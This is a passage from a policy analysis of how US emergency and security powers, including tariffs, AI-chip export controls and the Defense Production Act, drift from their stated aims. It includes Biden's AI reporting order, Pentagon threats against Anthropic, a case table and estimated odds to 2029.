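The usual objection to these reforms is that Congress acts too slowly to meet sudden threats. Even the Brennan Center, which wants tighter limits, accepts that emergency powers exist because Congress is poorly suited to act at once in a crisis. A president may need to freeze a hostile government's money before that government can move it. Jimmy Carter froze Iran's assets in November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy.

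Most of the bills would not have stopped him, because they let a president act first and give Congress weeks to respond. Regular votes after that pose a harder problem, because they could weaken a president's bargaining position. Carter's freeze helped produce a settlement 14 months after he imposed it, and Iran might have held out longer if it had expected Congress to let the freeze lapse. But regular votes could also strengthen a president's position, since a freeze that Congress has approved is a more credible threat than one that depends on a single official.

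If BIS had to announce a chip export rule months before it took effect, Chinese companies could stockpile chips in the meantime. Having Congress approve the rule afterward would avoid this, provided the rule stayed in force until the vote.

The need for speed is a weaker argument for most of the tariffs. Trump put tariffs on cars in 2025 based on a 2019 report, and the Commerce Department took nearly nine months to investigate chips. Sixty days for a vote would have been short compared with either delay. A vote might still have limited the president's freedom to change a rate or grant an exemption whenever negotiations required it, which he valued. How much of that freedom a security law needs to give him depends on whether the negotiations are about security.

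## Why do security powers spread, and how likely is it for AI chips?

Scholars disagree about why emergency and security powers outgrow the purposes that justified them, and some do not see the growth as a failure. Most of their explanations address why powers grow in scope, and are less helpful on why officials would use a security power to raise money or win a trade deal, as has happened with AI chips several times since 2025.

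### Powers left over from a crisis

The economist Robert Higgs argued in his book *Crisis and Leviathan* that the American government grew through a "ratchet effect". The government takes on new powers in a war or depression. Afterward it gives up many of them but not all, so it enters the next crisis with more power than it had before the last one. According to a summary by the Independent Institute, a research organization, Higgs also blamed these leftover powers for the failure of later reforms. Econlib's *Government Growth* describes how such powers become part of statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War.

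If Higgs is right, powers should grow fastest during a crisis and shrink only partly afterward. The Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress kept after the First World War, fits this account well. But BIS imposed AI chip controls in 2022 without a sudden crisis and has widened them since, during both trade disputes and truces. Econlib also describes growth during crises as adding to a century-long trend toward bigger government, so crises cannot be the whole explanation.

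### Old laws with new uses

Powers also grow when government lawyers rediscover an old law. In December 1937, after Japanese aircraft bombed an American gunboat in China, the Treasury's general counsel concluded in a secret memorandum that TWEA allowed the president to declare an emergency and cut off Japan's access to foreign exchange. Roosevelt had used the same law to close the banks but had forgotten about it.

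He decided not to use it against Japan. But when Germany invaded Denmark and Norway in April 1940, a Treasury lawyer rewrote the 1937 papers to freeze those countries' assets in the United States. Congress amended the law a month later to confirm that the freeze was legal, and by June 1941 the freeze covered almost all of Europe. Each step made the next one easier because officials could cite their earlier use of the power and Congress's approval of it.

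If powers grow this way, we would expect new measures to rest on old, loosely worded laws, and measures that a court blocks to return under another law. The tariffs of 2026 fit both predictions. After the IEEPA tariffs were blocked in court, Trump turned to laws from 1974 and 1930. Export controls on chips fit less well, because they rest on a 2018 law that Congress wrote with technology exports in mind.

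### Exceptions that Congress left alone

In *Trade's Security Exceptionalism* (2020), law professor Kathleen Claussen explains the growth of presidents' tariff powers by where Congress focused its attention. Congress kept adding procedures to control the powers to lower tariffs through trade agreements. It did little to control the powers to raise tariffs for reasons of security or unfair treatment, because people did not consider them part of the main trade program. A president who wanted high tariffs could therefore use the powers with the fewest checks.

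Several of these laws were meant to open markets. Section 338, which Trump used against Canada in 2026, goes back to a power that President Warren Harding and the Tariff Commission sought in the early 1920s to make other countries treat American goods fairly. Congress designed Section 301 partly as a threat to push foreign governments to lower their barriers. *The Normalization of Trade Security Exceptionalism* (Claussen, 2020) described the security exceptions as becoming the new normal, at a time when more than 20 lawsuits were pending over Section 232 alone.

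Claussen's history also affects what counts as a change of goal. In 2018 the Court of International Trade suggested, in *Severstal Export v. United States*, that Section 232 might not allow a president to use tariff threats as leverage in unrelated negotiations. Claussen thinks the historical record is more mixed than the court implied, and that the objection is even weaker for Section 301 and related statutes. Bargaining is part of Section 301's purpose, so a president who uses it to win a concession may be doing what Congress intended. Under Section 232, the same bargain needs a link to the imports that threaten security.

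In *The New National Security Challenge to the Economic Order*, Heath argues that security powers spread because governments have widened their definition of security. During the Cold War, they mostly defined it by their rivalry with other states. After 1989 they added threats that have no enemy behind them, such as pandemics and climate change. Defense agencies had a reason to accept the broader definition because they wanted to protect their budgets after the Soviet Union collapsed. Heath argues that new but sincere security claims are a greater long-term danger to trade rules than abusive ones, because judges and trade tribunals find sincere claims harder to reject.

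If Heath is right, powers should widen steadily even when officials act in good faith. The November 2026 rule on data centers abroad is a good example, because BIS justified it by a broader threat than the one it described in 2022. The new danger may be real, but it covers far more companies. The chip controls are closer to the Cold War pattern than most of Heath's examples, however, because their main target is a rival state.

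### Growth that Congress accepts

In *Small Emergencies* (2006), the constitutional law scholar Kim Lane Scheppele reads the same history differently. She argues that the United States has been in one state of emergency or another almost continuously since the First World War, and that its legal system has absorbed emergencies into ordinary public law. Having presidents act without legal authority may be worse. Casey and colleagues describe how presidents in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often did so in a crisis, risking impeachment and personal lawsuits, and left Congress to decide afterward whether to protect them. In the twentieth century Congress began to grant emergency powers in advance, and the National Emergencies Act now covers 117 laws that do this.

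If security powers grow because legislators choose to delegate them, Congress should eventually approve or rewrite what presidents have done. It did so for export controls when it passed the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), but both chambers voted to end the 2025 tariffs on Canada.

In *States of Emergency as a Script for Undermining Constitutional Government*, Scheppele (2023) again argues that governments in a crisis change the law rather than abandon it. As the title indicates, such changes can be used to undermine constitutional government. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, argues that marking off areas for emergency government has "normalized adventurism in those areas". However, the legal scholars Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos argue that presidents can use emergency powers for good under limited conditions, according to the abstract in Notice & Comment's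 *Ad Law Reading Room*.

### When permission has a price

None of these theories explains well why a security duty would turn into a source of revenue. *National Security and the New Command Economy* comes closer. It describes five roles that companies now play in American security policy. In one, the government uses a company's products as negotiating leverage. In another, it extracts money from the company in exchange for security approvals. The paper calls some of these arrangements illegal.

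Both roles have appeared with AI chips, in the H20 licenses and the 25% charge. Once a company or country needs an official's permission, the official can ask for something in return. Goals should therefore change more often where officials grant exceptions one at a time than where a rule applies equally to everyone.

The older cases only partly support this. Trump's country exemptions from the steel tariffs became trade bargains, as the theory suggests. But Johnson limited investment abroad in 1968 without selling permission. He relied on an old emergency because he needed legal authority quickly.

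### A Korean War law and AI training runs

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a test case outside trade. Congress passed it in 1950 to mobilize industry and speed up production for the Korean War. According to Bell, in *Defense Production Act 1950 2020*, it gave Harry Truman power to put military contracts first, allocate materials, requisition equipment and control wages and prices. Congress began to narrow these powers during the war. It later phased out price controls and property seizures, as *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* describes.

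Presidents put the remaining powers to wider use. Trump used the DPA to get ventilators made during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Joe Biden used it for fire hoses in 2021 and baby formula in 2022. Grabow (2026) calls the law a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" in *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the Cato Institute, and blames both parties. The law also still serves its original purpose. In June 2026 Trump used it to increase weapons production after a war with Iran had depleted American stocks, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026).

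#### What Biden required

On October 30, 2023, Biden used the DPA to make AI developers report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level that no publicly known model had clearly reached at the time. A developer using chips that just met the 2022 export limit, at 300 trillion operations a second, would have to run 10,000 of them at full speed for just over a year to reach it. Biden set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

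Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things. Companies had to report the location and computing power of any cluster with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 330,000 of the same chips.

The stated purpose of the safety test reporting requirement was to make sure AI was safe, reliable and available, including for national defense and critical infrastructure. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported in January that the requirement was about to take effect and that the administration was also considering legislation.

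Republicans called the order "overreach", and their 2024 party platform promised to repeal it. The basic objection is that Congress wrote the DPA to mobilize production, but Biden used it to supervise a new industry, with no war or shortage to justify it and no vote in Congress.

Defenders could answer that Biden chose the mildest part of the law. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Biden used the law's information-gathering title rather than its powers to compel production. The Commerce Department has long used that title to survey industries that matter to defense. Officials could not judge whether a model might help someone design a weapon without knowing that the model existed and how it had performed in tests.

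The justification is stronger for some of the reports than for others. Test results on weapons and the location of the largest clusters bear directly on national defense, while checks on the general safety of a commercial chatbot have much less to do with it. The order is best read as expanding the law's scope to the outer edge of its purpose, though a reader who thinks Biden mainly wanted to regulate AI could reasonably call it a change of goal.

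Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and three days later described earlier AI policies as barriers to American innovation. BIS had proposed a rule in September 2024 to require regular reporting, but had not finalized it. The requirement ended without action by a court or Congress because it rested on one president's order and the next president opposed it.

#### Threats since the repeal

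The Trump administration later threatened to use a stronger part of the same law against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude AI models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to drop these limits. If it refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the DPA to make it tailor its model to military needs, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

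The strength of the government's legal case depends on what it demands. The DPA clearly lets the government have its orders filled first for a product that a company already sells. It also lets the president require companies to accept contracts and allocate their services on "such conditions" as defense requires, but presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. The government could argue that Claude without the usage limits is the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could answer that it sells no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein quotes another lawyer's view that neither argument is "a slam dunk", but thinks the law's broad wording may favor the government. Forcing Anthropic to retrain the model would be much harder to defend, because the result would look like a new product.

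The Pentagon also wanted to keep suppliers from setting military policy through their terms of sale, so it sought contracts that allowed any lawful use. But its two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to the military and the other treats its technology as essential. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress had not passed the law to help Trump and Hegseth "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limits in a statement two days after the meeting.

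Biden's reporting order may have helped Hegseth by serving as a precedent even after it ended. Rozenshtein points out that once a president had applied the Defense Production Act to AI, it became harder for a company to argue that the law does not cover AI at all.

In November 2026, The Washington Post reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the DPA to press Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. The Pentagon said the discussions "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). The law does not let a president choose a company's executives, but an administration official said it could force Nvidia to move production to less profitable military work (The Jerusalem Post, *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*).

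If the report is accurate, the goal clearly changed, because the threat had nothing to do with increasing production. It also shows that the DPA gives the government more leverage over a chip company than over a model developer. A chip is an ordinary manufactured product, so an order to supply the military first would have a strong legal basis whatever the motive.

### Eleven cases

The table compares cases from trade, export controls and the DPA. The last column lists what, if anything, ended or limited each measure.

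| Case | Stated aim | Later aim | What stopped it, or did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA price controls and seizures, 1950 | Korean War production | None; the powers shrank | Congress phased them out |
| Limits on investment abroad, 1968 | Korean War emergency | Protecting the dollar | Nothing then; Congress barred such reuse in 1977 |
| Export controls under emergency law, 1983–2018 | Keeping technology from adversaries | The same | Congress replaced the emergencies with ECRA |
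| Oil import findings, 1987–1999 | Reducing dependence on foreign oil | None; no restrictions followed | Officials advised against them |
| Doubled steel tariff on Turkey, 2018 | Keeping American mills busy | Pressure over a jailed pastor | Courts allowed it; Trump reversed it in 2019 |
| AI reports under the DPA, 2023 | Defense production | Oversight of AI safety (disputed) | The next president revoked it |
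| IEEPA tariffs, 2025 | Drug trafficking and trade deficits | Revenue as well (disputed) | The Supreme Court |
| Chip caps on friendly countries, 2025 | Keeping chips from China's military | Keeping the AI industry in the United States | The next administration never enforced them |
| Rule on affiliates of listed companies, 2025 | Stopping purchases through subsidiaries | Trade truce with China | Nothing; the suspension continues |
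| 25% charge on chips for China, 2026 | Reducing dependence on foreign chips | A share of export sales | No court or law; weak Chinese demand limited the revenue |
| Rule on data centers abroad, 2026 | Keeping computing power from China | The same, with a broader threat | In force |

The power's goal changed in five of the eleven cases, and two cases are disputed. In two others, the goal stayed the same but the power reached further or lasted longer. In the remaining two, the power shrank or officials chose not to use it.

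Congress was slow to change these powers, but its changes lasted. A new president could end a predecessor's measure almost at once, as Trump did with Biden's AI reports and chip caps, which domestic companies disliked. He kept and expanded the 2022 and 2023 limits on sales to China, which had support in both parties. A measure seems most likely to survive when both parties accept its aim, whether or not officials later use it for something else.

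### The odds for AI chips

The estimates below are judgments, not calculations. They run to January 20, 2029, when Trump's term ends, because so many of these measures depend on him.

| What could happen by then | Rough chance |
|---|---|
| A new rule or tariff reaches more chips, buyers or places for the same security aim | 95% |
| A new chip measure, or a new loosening of an old one, mainly serves revenue or an unrelated bargain | 75% |
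| Revenue or bargaining becomes the main purpose of the chip controls as a whole | 15% |

Controls on AI chips are almost certain to widen further. BIS widened them in 2023, 2025 and 2026 to serve their original aim, though it later suspended one of the changes. Each time, Chinese buyers had an obvious way around the older rule. They will probably find others, because chips keep improving and a company can now get computing power without owning any hardware. The government is also weighing broader chip tariffs, and Congress could require location checks. The main uncertainty is that a major settlement with China might freeze new controls.

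The chance that the goal will change again is lower but still high. The H20 licenses, the suspension of the affiliates rule and the 25% charge all depended on permission that officials could grant or withhold. Officials still have that discretion, and negotiations with China continue. But the charge has raised little money, Congress is investigating Nvidia, and a court might hear a challenge. Any of these could make officials more careful about the next bargain.

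The controls as a whole are much less likely to lose their security purpose, because BIS still presumes it will deny licenses for the most powerful chips, and the duty brings in too little for the Treasury to depend on it. Security can remain the main purpose of the controls while officials trade away parts of them.

#### How much the record can bear

Eleven cases are too few for precise odds, and all of them come from one country. Trump was president in five, including three of the four that concern chips, so the table may reflect one president's methods more than security powers in general. The cases are also not independent, because the same officials, advisers and lawyers worked on several of the recent ones.

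Cases also attract attention when something goes wrong. Before 2017, officials completed 17 Section 232 cases outside oil and found no threat in 16 of them. The table includes none of those 16, and adding them would lower the share of cases with a changed goal from five in 11 to five in 27. The lower share is probably a better guide to how these laws worked in the twentieth century, but a worse one to the next two years.

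The coding is also open to dispute. Someone who considers keeping the AI industry in the United States a security aim would count Biden's chip caps as scope growth. Someone who thinks rare earths matter more to the military than the affiliates rule does would count the truce the same way. Those two changes would leave only three cases coded as changes of goal. A critic of the chip controls could recode the data-center rule from scope growth to a change of goal, arguing that BIS has not shown how much China's military gains from civilian computing power.

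### Signs to watch

The estimated likelihood of another change of goal would rise if officials attached a payment, a purchase or an unrelated investment to a chip license, or extended the 25% charge to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It would also rise if they gave companies relief from a wider chip tariff in return for something other than chip production, or if they issued a DPA order to Nvidia after a dispute with the company rather than a military shortage.

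The estimate should fall if officials give up something significant to keep a measure close to its purpose. For example, BIS could allow American laboratories to test chips in Taiwan and give up most of the revenue from the charge. It could also let the affiliates rule take effect in January 2027 and publish evidence about the subsidiaries it covers. Publishing the commerce secretary's chip report, with a stated level of American production at which the tariffs would end, would also be a good sign.

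Chinese chip production may be the clearest test of whether the controls as a whole have expanded beyond their purpose, because BIS promised in 2023 to adjust them as that production developed. If China started making chips as good as a controlled American model in large numbers, officials would need another reason to keep refusing to release that model. If they released it only in return for a payment or a trade concession, the control would have become a bargaining tool.
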